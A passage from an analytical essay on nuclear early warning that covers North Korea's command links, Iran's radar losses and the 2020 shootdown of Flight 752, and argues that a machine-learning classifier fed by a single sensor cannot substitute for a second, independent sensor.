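A satellite would therefore be less useful here than in the Pakistani example. Suppose half of all attacks on the leadership would include ballistic missiles, and the satellite would detect those missiles 90 percent of the time. It would detect nothing in 55 percent of attacks, so the lack of a detection would reduce the odds of an attack by less than half. In the Pakistani example, the lack of a detection cut the odds of a nuclear attack to about a fifth.

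Military exercises could also cause a false alarm that a second sensor would not correct. Davenport notes that the United States and South Korea have simulated strikes on North Korea's leadership in joint exercises. The aircraft in an exercise are real, so a second sensor would only confirm their presence. The two allies ended their August 2026 exercise early at Washington's request. Cutting back exercise flights in a crisis might prevent more false alarms than a new sensor would.

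If the sensors detected nothing, the first sign of an attack might be an explosion or a dead telephone line. Cheon says that the North Korean military relies mostly on telephones but also uses radio and couriers, and that underground fibre-optic cables probably connect Kim's headquarters to the missile bases. In *Command and Control in North Korea*, Narang and Panda (2017) expect the United States and its allies to disrupt these communications in a war. Missile crews would then not know whether Kim was alive, and would be under pressure to fire before they lost their weapons.

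By Bayes' rule, a dead line is poor evidence in wartime that Kim has been killed. Suppose missile crews would lose contact in 90 percent of the attacks that killed him. If the line also fails on one ordinary day in 1,000, losing contact has a likelihood ratio of 900. But if jamming and bombing cut the line on half of all days in a war even while Kim is alive, the ratio is only 1.8. The crews would learn almost nothing from losing contact during the kind of crisis in which the automatic clause is most likely to apply.

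### Why early warning may matter less to North Korea

North Korea arguably does not depend on early warning. According to 38 North's 2022 article, an automatic plan requires only that someone detect an attack that warrants a nuclear response and send a one-way order. Once bombs had fallen on Pyongyang, the attack would be evident without radar. Mobile launchers could survive to carry out the order, and the Institute for the Study of War believes that Kim has prioritized mobile weapons that can survive an attack.

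North Korea may also be unable to launch on warning in peacetime. Cheon thinks a party organisation probably stores the warheads separately, and a special unit would have to take them to the missile bases and mount them. This would take longer than a missile's six-minute flight. A false alarm on an ordinary day is therefore probably less dangerous than the law suggests. But Cheon wrote in 2019, and APLN says the 2022 law requires the forces to be ready to launch in any circumstances, so the weapons may now be kept at higher readiness.

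In a crisis, Kim might decide to fire before any enemy missile was in the air. Korda (2022) thinks North Korea could use nuclear weapons early in a conflict if it expected an invasion or an attempt to remove the regime. Narang and Panda also expect early use, because Kim could soon lose his weapons and contact with the crews. Such a decision would depend mainly on his beliefs about his enemies' intentions, which an infrared warning satellite cannot detect.

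These arguments are convincing for retaliation after a confirmed attack, but less so once crews have mounted the warheads and received their advance orders. Somebody still has to decide whether the event that triggers the plan has happened. A commander who had lost contact with Pyongyang but whose working radar showed no attack would have some reason to wait. Without the radar, he would have only his orders and the loss of contact to go on. Some orders might also be almost impossible to withdraw. Cheon suggests that Kim could give a ship or submarine a target and an attack time in advance, but says cancelling the mission would be a great challenge.

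Delegation could make Kim more patient, because he has less reason to act on an unconfirmed warning if a command organisation at another site can retaliate after his death. But it would also give the decision to people who might know less than he does. 38 North's 2022 article warns that if Kim gave lower-level commanders authority in advance, they might launch by mistake because they lacked a clear picture of events. A second telephone line to Pyongyang by a separate route would probably help these commanders more than an infrared warning satellite.

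## Iran's radars and the shooting down of Flight 752

Iran has no known nuclear weapon, so it uses warnings to decide whether to fire at an approaching aircraft or missile and whether to launch conventional ballistic missiles in return. On January 8, 2020, an Iranian air-defence crew near Tehran mistook Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. It is one of the best-documented cases of a fatal decision based on a single sensor.

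### Iran's nuclear status in late 2026

Nobody outside Iran can fully verify what nuclear material it has. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the International Atomic Energy Agency told its members on November 13 that Iran had still not let inspectors back into the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The agency could not account for Iran's highly enriched uranium, some of which is close to weapons grade. It also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the bombing began.

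A new war began on February 28, 2026, and further strikes hit nuclear facilities (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran restore the UN nuclear agency's access (Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026)). None of this is evidence that Iran has built a nuclear weapon. If it did build one, its leaders would at first have to rely on their current warning network.

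Iran's conventional retaliation does not depend on early warning. On September 1, 2026, Iranian media reported that Iran was firing missiles and drones in response to American strikes that had already landed (Salina Post, *New details on latest U.S. military strikes on Iran*, 2026). A launch on a false alarm could still widen a war, because Israel, which most experts believe has nuclear weapons, would then be under an attack it had not provoked.

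### Radars and satellites

Iran's long-range radars include the home-built Ghadir and the Russian Rezonans-NE. Iran gives the Ghadir a range of 1,100 km, and the Russian manufacturer claims about the same for the Rezonans-NE. As with Indian and Pakistani radars, the published ranges are claims rather than test results. Iran's anti-aircraft missile batteries, including the S-300s that Russia delivered in 2016, also have their own radars.

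In principle, the long-range radars could track a ballistic missile from Israel. If a radar near Iran's western border were 1,000 km from the launch site and could point no lower than three degrees, it would detect a missile above the site only once the missile passed about 130 km in altitude. A missile on an efficient 1,500 km flight climbs to about 350 km, so it would be in view for several minutes. But Israel and the United States have relied heavily on aircraft and cruise missiles, which can stay below the radars' horizon until they are much closer.

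Iran's satellites include the small Noor series, which the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) launched, and Khayyam, which Russia launched for Iran in 2022. These are imaging satellites in low orbit, and Iran has no satellite known to detect missile launches. There also seems to be no public evidence that Russia shares warnings from its infrared satellites with Iran. Iran therefore has no known dual coverage against ballistic missiles.

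### What the strikes of 2024 to 2026 destroyed

Israel began attacking Iran's radars before the wars of 2025 and 2026. In April 2024 it damaged the radar of an S-300 battery near Isfahan. That October it struck more air-defence sites, and the Iranian military acknowledged limited damage to radars in the west and around Tehran. In June 2025 Israel attacked air defences from the first day of the war, and within days its military claimed control of the air over Tehran.

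There is no reliable public count of the radars Iran has lost, but the strikes of 2026 show a cycle of destruction and repair:

| Date in 2026 | What each side reported |
|---|---|
| June 8 | Israel said it had destroyed newly deployed systems meant to restore Iran's ability to detect attacks |
| June 11 | The United States reported hitting air defences, radars and communication sites |
| June 26 | The United States reported hitting missile, drone and radar sites |
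| July | Iran said it had quickly repaired or replaced damaged air-defence systems during the war |
| September 1 | The United States reported hitting air defences, radars and communication sites again |
| November 26 | Iran said new air-defence systems were ready |

The Israeli statement appears in Naharnet's *Israel says struck and dismantled 'strategic defense systems' in Iran* (2026). Israel National News carried the American announcement of June 11. Sampson's *US strikes Iranian missile, drone, radar sites* (2026) covers the later June strikes, and DVIDS's *CENTCOM Completes Strikes on IRGC Targets in Iran* lists the targets of September 1. The Iranian claims come from two reports by Press TV, a state television network: *Iran’s indigenous air defense systems rapidly replaced during war* (2026) and a later one.

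President Trump told Fox News that Iran had tried to rebuild its radar because it "can't see anything". He added, "We waited until it was almost built and then we hit it" (The Yeshiva World's *Iran’s Radar System Was Almost Rebuilt* (2026)). He was probably exaggerating how little Iran can detect. But all the governments involved agree that Iran has lost equipment and keeps trying to replace it, and the repeated American and Israeli strikes suggest that Iran has replaced some of it.

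The missile force may have recovered faster than the sensors. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly fixing sites bombed by US, Israel faster than anticipated* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Iran was repairing its missile bases sooner than expected. Irish and Saul (2026), in *Exclusive-Iran to get Chinese shoulder-launched missile systems in weeks, sources say*, reported that Iran had also ordered up to 400 Chinese launchers, worth $60–70 million, for short-range defence. Shoulder-fired missiles usually home in on heat, but only over a few kilometres and after a soldier has pointed them at a target, so they do not give Iran a second type of early-warning sensor.

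Radars are easy to disable first because they have to transmit to work, so an enemy can locate them by their radio signals. The largest ones also cannot move. An infrared warning satellite only receives, and it orbits out of reach of most weapons, but bombs can destroy the ground station or communication lines that carry its reports.

Scanlon (2026), in *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower*, reported that Iran had also hit radar systems at American bases in the Gulf. The United States lost some of its ability to track missiles there, but its satellites could still detect launches. When Iran loses a radar, it has no second type of sensor to fall back on, so operators can no longer tell from an empty screen whether the sky is empty. Air-defence crews must then depend more on their vehicles' small radars. The crew that shot down Flight 752 depended on such a radar even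 though Iran's larger network was still intact.

### The shooting down of Flight 752

At about 2 a.m. on January 8, 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. Iran expected the United States to strike back, so it put its air defences on their highest alert and placed mobile missile units around Tehran, but it did not close the airspace over the city.

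The fullest public account is the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), written by a team of officials with access to classified intelligence. Iran's accident investigators had published their final report three months earlier. Both governments had a stake in the findings. Iran had reason to blame one operator and left its military's wider role out of the investigation. Canada had lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations. Its team also could not examine the crash site or question the missile crew. The two reports still agree on most of the sequence of events.

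The unit was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and missiles and usually has a crew of three or four. Its missiles have a range of 12 to 16 km. Flight 752, a Boeing 737, took off from Tehran's main international airport at 6:12 a.m. and followed its normal route to the northwest. The times below come mostly from Iran's investigation.

| Tehran time | Event | Seconds after the operator detected a threat |
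|---|---|---|
| 6:13:56 | The operator classifies the aircraft as a threat | 0 |
| 6:14:19 | He tries to report it to a command centre, but the message does not get through | 23 |
| 6:14:39 | He fires the first missile | 43 |
| 6:14:56 | The missile explodes near the aircraft | 60 |
| 6:15:09 | He fires a second missile | 73 |
| 6:18:23 | The aircraft crashes | 267 |

Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the IRGC's aerospace force, said the operator had ten seconds to decide. By Iran's own timeline, the operator took 43 seconds, including 20 after the failed call. A cruise missile flying at 900 km/h would cover 12 km in 48 seconds, so a real threat would also have required a very quick decision.

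According to *Other Claims*, a section of the Canadian team's report, missile experts told the team that the operator could probably have stopped a missile from hitting the aircraft after launch by ending its radar guidance. This would have given him another 17 seconds to reconsider before the first explosion. But he had no new information in that time, and he fired again half a minute after the first launch.

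### How an airliner came to look like a cruise missile

A vehicle's radar measures the direction of a target relative to the vehicle. To place the target on a map, the system also needs the direction the vehicle is facing. Iran's investigators concluded that the crew had not realigned the system correctly after moving the vehicle.

According to World of Aviation's account of Iran's July 2020 report, the aircraft was on a heading of 309 degrees, roughly northwest, but the system showed 56 degrees, roughly northeast. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) also reported this 107-degree error, while Iran's final report put it at 105. The same rotation moved the airport's apparent direction from southeast to southwest, so an airliner leaving Tehran's airport looked like something approaching Tehran from the direction of Iraq, where an American attack might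 have come from.

The misalignment explains only the false direction. Experts consulted by the Canadian team said it would not have changed the aircraft's apparent speed or climb. An airliner climbs steadily after take-off, which an attacking cruise missile normally does not do. However, it is unclear how precisely the operator's equipment displayed altitude, and his main screen may have shown every unidentified object with the same symbol.

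The origin of the error is also uncertain. Iran said the crew had moved the vehicle 100 metres at 4:54 a.m. and then left it on standby until 6:07, five minutes before Flight 752 took off. The Government of Canada doubted this explanation because a vehicle that drives such a short distance under its own power does not normally need realignment, and a unit on the highest alert was unlikely to have spent over an hour on standby.

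The dispute over whether the radar was on matters because four other airliners left the airport between 4:54 and the take-off of Flight 752. If it was on, each of them probably appeared to come from the wrong direction, and the crew's commanders had four chances to notice the error. If it was on standby, Flight 752 was the first departure the crew could have seen after the unit moved. The Canadian team thought it much more likely that the radar was on, but Iran has not released the unit's recordings.

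### The checks that failed

Iran's air-defence organisation already knew about the flight. According to the *Factual Report- PS752 Accident investigation*, air traffic controllers sent the military the airliner's request to start its engines at about 5:54, some 20 minutes before the operator fired, and the military approved it. By Iran's account, a military coordination centre also received civilian radar data on the flight. Nobody has explained why this information did not reach the missile crew.

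Military approval was the only precaution that applied to Flight 752. One of the main questions in the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) is why airlines were still flying in Iran hours after Iran launched missiles. Iran's military had judged the risk of misidentifying aircraft from the airport to be low. This judgment depended on the approvals reaching the people who could fire.

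Hajizadeh suggested that either heavy traffic or jamming had blocked the operator's call. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming but thought it plausible that the network was overloaded. As in the North Korean example, a dead line was poor evidence of an attack, because networks tend to overload during an alert.

Under Iran's rules, an operator who cannot reach the centre and has no order is not authorised to fire, according to the July 2020 report quoted in OPSGROUP's *UIA flight 752 Iran military shot down plane after chain of errors*. The Canadian team found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator broke this rule. But the vehicle evidently did not need a signal from the centre to launch a missile, so one crew could fire without the confirmation the rule required.

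The crew may have had other ways to check:

- Airliners carry transponders that identify them, and Flight 752's was working. However, Russian military equipment may use different radio frequencies from civilian transponders, so the vehicle may not have been able to read the reply.
- Tor-M1 vehicles can carry a television camera, which might have shown the airliner's flashing lights in the dark.
- Some countries mark civilian air routes on the screens of older systems by hand. The misalignment would have put this aircraft outside its marked route, unless someone noticed that all the traffic was in the wrong place.

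The camera, like a fighter pilot's eyes, would have provided dual phenomenology in the broad sense. It is not known whether this vehicle had a working camera or whether the operator checked it.

The radar had detected a real object, but its vehicle had been set up with the wrong alignment. Another radar with the correct alignment would have shown an aircraft climbing away from the airport, so a second type of sensor was not strictly necessary. An infrared warning satellite would not have helped, because it would probably have missed both an airliner and a low-flying cruise missile.

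### Why the operator could have been so sure

An invented example shows how much the alignment mattered. Suppose the operator thought that any new object had a one in ten chance of being a cruise missile, and that half of all cruise missiles would approach from the southwest at that height, but only one airliner in 1,000 would. Detecting an object on that approach would then have a likelihood ratio of 500, and would raise his estimate of the chance that it was a missile to 98 percent.

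Suppose that one vehicle in 50 is misaligned after a hurried move, and that a misaligned radar makes a departing airliner match this picture. About 21 airliners in 1,000 would then match it, instead of one. The likelihood ratio would fall to about 24, and the chance of a missile to 73 percent.

Whether 73 percent is enough to justify firing depends on how many people each mistake would kill. If a cruise missile would kill 20 people and shooting down an airliner would kill 176, firing saves lives on average only when the chance of a missile is above 90 percent. An operator who trusted his alignment would fire, while one who allowed for a 2 percent chance that it was wrong would wait. Both would see the same thing on the screen, so the operator could have learned about the error only from a source that did not depend on his vehicle's alignment.

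### How far the case applies to early warning

Flight 752 is direct evidence that trained people may kill on the basis of one sensor's reading when they expect an attack and cannot reach anyone who knows better. It is weaker evidence about national leaders, because the operator was making a local decision about one aircraft and his own vehicle might have been the target. A president deciding whether to retaliate would have more advisers and, in most cases, more time.

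People made the decision, and there is no indication that machine learning was involved. The vehicle's software marked radar contacts as targets when they met set criteria, but the operator judged what this one was. The case is therefore not evidence that a machine-learning classifier would have done better or worse. A classifier that used speed and climb might have recognised an airliner, but one that relied heavily on direction would have made the same error.

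The shooting down of Flight 752 is also a single case, well known because it ended in disaster. Other crews on alert that night evidently did not shoot down the airliners they tracked. The case therefore does not show how often an operator with one sensor makes a fatal mistake.

### The American warning on the same night

A few hours earlier, American forces had also acted on data from one type of sensor. Infrared satellites detected the Iranian missiles in time for troops in Iraq to take cover. C4ISRNET (2021) interviewed the crew in Colorado who handled the warning.

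After Soleimani's death, the crew had planned how to point the satellites' more accurate staring sensors at the region. When the missiles launched, the crew could tell their class and where they were heading. An officer then relayed the warning by telephone in largely standard wording. A senior Space Force general put the missiles' flight time at six minutes. The Space Force has not disclosed how long the warning took, but the squadron's commander said it went out within half the time the rules allowed.

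That was barely enough for some of the troops. Security forces at Al Asad air base heard the alert over the radio and ran back to their vehicle. As they closed the door, the first missile landed 100 metres away. Nobody died in the attack, although 110 people later needed treatment for brain injuries. The satellite warnings helped, but commanders had also evacuated part of the bases beforehand because intelligence officers predicted an attack that night.

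The Americans had several advantages over the Iranian operator, the most important being a working telephone line. They also saw many hot rocket plumes coming from a country they expected to launch an attack, which is a much clearer signal than one moving object on a radar screen. And they had plenty of practice, as the squadron detected about 1,000 missiles in 2020.

The crew did not wait for a radar to confirm the attack, and did not need to, because a false alarm would have done little harm. The Iranian operator also had a report from one type of sensor, but his response would kill everyone on board Flight 752 if the report was wrong.

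## Why a machine-learning verdict from one sensor cannot be cross-checked

A government that cannot afford a second type of sensor might hope that better software could take its place. Engineers could train a machine-learning classifier on data from the country's radars, and officers could treat its output as a verdict on whether an attack is under way. This verdict might well be more accurate than the judgement of a tired operator. The argument that it still could not replace a second sensor has five premises:

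1. A program computes the verdict from one sensor's data, so the verdict cannot hold more information about an attack than those data do.
2. A fault or an unusual natural signal in the sensor passes into the verdict.
3. Nobody can read the confidence score as a likelihood ratio, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack to calibrate it on.
4. A second model that receives the same data will share many of the first model's errors.
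5. Without a second sensor, nothing outside the data can contradict the verdict in time.

A mathematical theorem establishes the limit on information. The claim about shared errors rests on experiments in other fields. The shortage of time depends on how far the missiles fly and what the government plans to do.

### The limit on information

The data-processing inequality applies to three quantities in a chain, X → Y → Z, where Z depends on X only through Y. Here X is whether an attack is under way, Y is the sensor's data and Z is the classifier's verdict. The theorem is:

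I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that no processing of the sensor's data can increase what they reveal about an attack. The two sides are equal only if the verdict keeps all the information in the data about whether there is an attack.

Likelihood ratios make the limit easier to see. The sensor in the earlier invented example detected 90 percent of attacks and raised a false alarm on one day in 1,000, so its reports had a likelihood ratio of 900. Suppose its reports come from two kinds of trace. A strong trace appears in 60 percent of attacks and on one quiet day in 10,000, for a ratio of 6,000. A faint trace appears in another 30 percent of attacks and on nine quiet days in 10,000, for a ratio of about 333. A simple alarm that goes off for both has a ratio of 900, which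 is the average of the two ratios weighted by each trace's share of false alarms.

A classifier that could tell the traces apart would improve on the simple alarm, because officers would know when they had the stronger evidence. But its verdict could never have a ratio above 6,000, because no trace in the data has a higher one. Two independent sensors reached a ratio of 810,000 in the same example.

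Machine learning could still help without contradicting the theorem. A satellite processor that discards every signal below a threshold also discards some information, which a classifier could use. The theorem also allows for one sensor to be enough, since a verdict based on nearly perfect data could be nearly perfect too.

Training does not remove this limit, because it teaches the classifier what missiles look like in general but adds no evidence about the event in progress. Engineers could give the program more information by adding intelligence reports or news of troop movements to the input, but it would then mix political suspicion with sensor data, as Bruce Blair feared NORAD was doing.

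### How errors in the data reach the verdict

An experiment in radio astronomy tested a classifier that lacked the data needed to expose a false signal. Astronomers searching for signals from alien technology point a telescope at a star, then away from it, and repeat. A signal from the star should appear only when the telescope points at it, while interference from Earth can appear in every recording. The image classifier tested by Imran (2026) in *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* receives only the recordings made while the telescope points at the star.

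Imran trained the classifier once and then added 15,000 artificial signals to real telescope recordings. The classifier detected 55 percent of the signals in its ordinary test data and raised a false alarm on about 1 percent of recordings without a signal. But for one shape of interference, the false-alarm rate reached 62.7 percent. The classifier was about as likely to flag this interference as it was to detect a genuine signal, even though the discarded recordings contained the evidence to tell the two apart.

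The classifier's detection rate for a signal of the familiar type fell from 59 percent to 9 percent as the signal got brighter. Few engineers would expect a strong signal to be harder to detect than a weak one, so they might not test for it. An attack with hundreds of missiles would produce stronger signals than most launches in a training archive.

Imran then tried to restore the missing comparison with a filter that checked the classifier's detections against the discarded recordings. The filter removed genuine detections at the same rate as false alarms. It was crude because it averaged each frequency over time, which blurred any signal that drifted. Its failure is a warning about adding a check as an afterthought, but it doesn't show that the comparison is useless.

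Cold War false alarms pose a similar problem. A classifier trained before September 1983 might have had no examples of sunlight reflecting off high clouds at the angle that caused that month's false alarm. Engineers could have added the episode to the training data afterwards, and the classifier would probably have recognised the next one, but training can remove only errors that somebody has already noticed.

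In November 1979, the false data on NORAD's display simulated a complete Soviet attack. A good classifier given these data would have reported an attack with high confidence, and a more realistic simulation would have raised that confidence further.

Enemies can also corrupt the data. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) points out that specially constructed input can make a neural network misidentify false data with high confidence. An attacker may be able to tamper with the training data too, so that the network learns the wrong thing. An enemy would usually have more reason to hide a real attack than to fake one, but either deception is easier against a single type of sensor.

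#### Whether simple alarms have the same defect

A verdict from one sensor cannot be cross-checked, whether or not machine learning produced it. An alarm that goes off when a signal crosses a fixed threshold also depends entirely on one sensor's data. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) uses the Soviet alarm of 1983 to illustrate the danger of false positives from AI, but the same episode shows that a warning system can produce them without AI.

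Machine learning can make the error harder for people to find. An engineer can explain that a threshold alarm went off because one square was brighter than a set value, and an officer can then look for glare. A neural network may combine thousands of values in a way that nobody can summarise, so it is harder to guess which conditions will mislead it. Horowitz and colleagues warn that badly designed automation could make early-warning systems more opaque to their users. A classifier may still raise fewer false alarms than a threshold, but whether it is safer depends on how convincing the remaining false alarms are.

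### Why the confidence score is not a likelihood ratio

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequencies, so that 90 percent of the events that receive a score of 0.9 really are missiles. Even a calibrated score is not a likelihood ratio, because it also depends on how common missiles were in the data used for calibration. The conversion is:

likelihood ratio = odds implied by the score ÷ odds in the calibration data

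Suppose half of the training examples were attacks, so the odds in the data were 1 to 1. A score of 0.99 then implies odds of 99 to 1, which is a likelihood ratio of 99. If the chance of an attack on a quiet day is one in a million, a report with that score raises it to only about one in 10,000. If the chance in a crisis is one in 1,000, the report raises it to 9 percent. A leader who heard "99 percent" would greatly overestimate the danger in both cases.

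*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people labelled medical images for training classifiers. When the condition of interest appeared in 20 percent rather than 50 percent of the test items given to the labellers, classifiers trained on their labels missed more cases and raised slightly fewer false alarms. The classifiers' scores were also less well calibrated than the labels.

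The conversion works only if the scores remain calibrated in a real attack. To check this, engineers would need to know how often a given score occurs during nuclear missile attacks and how often it occurs otherwise. They can estimate the second frequency from peacetime records, but they cannot measure the first because no country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another.

Even the peacetime false-alarm rate is hard to estimate when false alarms are rare. If every day carries the same independent chance of a false alarm, engineers need about 3,000 days without one, or eight years, to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000 days. To show that it is below one in a million days, they would need more than 8,000 years. Butler and Finelli of NASA similarly concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical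 testing cannot establish the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. Gravitational-wave physicists use time shifts to shorten the wait, but that method requires two detectors.

#### Launches from wars and tests

Recent wars and missile tests have given engineers thousands of real launches, enough to measure how well a classifier distinguishes rocket plumes from fires and sunlit clouds, and perhaps how well it identifies types of missile. This weakens the premise considerably, because many false alarms start with something that is not a missile.

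Leaders need to know whether their country is under nuclear attack, but most of the launches in the archive were tests or conventional strikes. An enemy planning a surprise nuclear attack would try to make it unlike anything the defender had seen, perhaps by using jamming, flattened trajectories or missiles from an unexpected part of the ocean. The infrared records also belong to countries with warning satellites, so India, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran would have to train a classifier mainly on radar tracks, many from their own missile tests, unless a partner shared its data.

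Simulated attacks could fill some of the gaps. Physicists searching for dark matter face a similar shortage of real examples. *Multi-channel, multi-template event reconstruction for SuperCDMS data using machine learning* (2025), on one such search, notes that assumptions built into a simulation can make its data differ from real detector data. Correcting the simulation may itself require a large set of real data. Missile engineers can check a simulated plume against real launches, but they have no real attack for testing their assumptions about an enemy's tactics.

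Special testing could still find many errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) recommends testing nuclear-related AI for false alarms, deliberate manipulation and model drift, which is a loss of accuracy as conditions change. It came out of a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists, where participants noted that AI models can be very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. Such tests can more easily show that a classifier is unsafe than that it is safe.

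### Why a second model adds little

If the radar data contain a false missile, even two flawless models would both report it, because they receive the same data. A second model can catch only the first one's mistakes in interpreting the data, and experiments suggest that it will catch fewer of these than one might expect.

#### Twenty-seven programs for one radar problem

In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs make independent errors. In a task resembling missile warning, each program examined simulated radar echoes, judged whether they came from a threatening object, and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

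Knight and Leveson had twenty-seven students at two American universities write programs from the same specification without discussing the task with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same one million random cases and checked the results against those of a thoroughly tested reference program. A program failed a case if any of its 241 results for that case was wrong.

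Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct in more than 99.9 percent of cases, and six of those never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 cases. They failed together in 1,255, about ten times as many. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. For example, when testing whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student checked for an angle of zero but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make the same mistakes there.

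They acknowledged that the programs were short, that most of the students had little professional experience, and that the result might not apply to other tasks. They concluded that using several programs may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, not that it never works.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI-written programs. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same geometric mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contained them.

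Using several programs still helped. Ron and colleagues took the majority result from every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. There were also 419 joint failures in each of the three languages, which suggests that voting removed mistakes unique to one program but not widespread ones.

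#### Correlated errors in language models

Large language models show the same pattern with much larger numbers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong gave the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if the wrong answers had been picked at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Replacing two mediocre models with two better ones may therefore reduce errors but make those that remain more alike.

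*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure, with the models that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but the vote did not show which one.

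In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three language models made forecasts on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

A standard formula shows how little an extra model adds at that level. If *n* models have errors of the same average size and each pair has a correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error, a measure of its spread, by:

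ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *n*

Averaging three models with a correlation of 0.77 reduces the variance by only about 15 percent, which makes them equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. Three human forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters.

Missile classifiers may be less alike than language models, which learn from much of the same text. But a state with one type of sensor would probably have to train all its classifiers on the same small archive. These studies give a reason for caution, but they don't estimate the correlation for actual warning software, which nobody outside the relevant governments can measure.

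This can greatly weaken a second model's agreement as evidence of an attack. Suppose the second model confirms 90 percent of the real attacks that the first one reports, but also repeats 60 percent of the first model's false alarms. Its agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, compared with 900 for the independent sensor in the earlier example.

Disagreement between two models would be more useful than agreement. Knight and Leveson describe two safety systems that respond to disagreement between programs. The Airbus A310 had two programs to control parts of its wings, and the system disconnected if their results differed by too much. Swedish railway signals turned red if two programs disagreed. A warning command could refuse to treat an attack as confirmed if its models disagreed. This would stop some false alarms, but not those that both models report.

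### Whether anything could contradict the verdict in time

Software can eliminate most random noise in a sensor's data by rejecting any series of radar echoes that does not fit a path shaped by gravity. But a research rocket or a falling rocket body obeys the same physical laws as a missile, and a good simulation also contains a realistic path, so checks within the data cannot expose false alarms from these sources.

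Indian leaders would have about 200 seconds left after a radar had tracked a missile from Pakistan on a flattened trajectory. If they had only the radar's verdict and intended to fire before the missile landed, they would probably have to decide before anyone could find independent evidence against that verdict.

The premise fails for a government that waits out the warning instead of launching, since it will soon learn whether the verdict was false. The argument is therefore strongest against using a single-sensor verdict for launch on warning, and much weaker against using it to send people to shelters or alert interceptor crews.

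#### Whether officers would overrule it

Many governments say that people will keep control of nuclear decisions, and an officer could in principle reject a classifier's verdict. But an officer who has only the same radar data is limited by what those data contain. To overrule the verdict for a good reason, the officer must either notice something the program missed or know something that was not in the data. Petrov did the latter in 1983, relying on his beliefs about how the United States would begin a war. According to Chatham House, he also knew that the system was new and relatively untested.

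A more reliable system might make such doubt less likely. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Horowitz and colleagues warn that users could surrender their judgement to an automated system in a crisis. If a classifier had been right 999 times out of 1,000, an officer who questioned its verdicts would usually have been wrong. After years of such performance, officers could become so used to accepting its verdicts that they also accept a wrong one.

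It is hard to say how strong automation bias would be, because warning crews work in secret and real crisis conditions are hard to reproduce. In the known cases, Petrov rejected an automated alarm, while the Iranian operator who shot down Flight 752 trusted an incorrect display. The Federation of American Scientists sensibly recommends testing the people and the AI together under realistic conditions, since testing the software alone would not detect this bias.

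Participants at its meeting also worried about speed. One panellist argued that delay can calm a crisis because it leaves time for diplomacy. A classifier could assess a track faster than people can, but this would help only if leaders used the time saved to seek other evidence instead of deciding sooner.

### China and the fused verdict

China is a harder case because it has both types of sensor needed for dual phenomenology. The US Department of Defense says that China uses large radars and infrared satellites to support an "early warning counterstrike", meaning retaliation before the enemy's first warheads explode. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, nevertheless conclude that China probably lacks the dual-phenomenology safeguard, partly because its researchers favour fusing the sensor data into one verdict.

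Several Chinese military studies propose programs that combine measurements from different sensors to recognise ballistic missiles. Researchers associated with a missile test complex in Xinjiang worked to make this process faster and more automatic. Some Chinese analysts also expect AI to help distinguish real alarms from false ones and leave more time for decisions. Richter and Tom think China may prefer this approach because waiting for two separate reports would slow its response.

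They also cite signs that China values speed over caution. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missed detections, unlike American military analysts. A research director in China's missile force later received praise for removing security measures that had slowed the command process.

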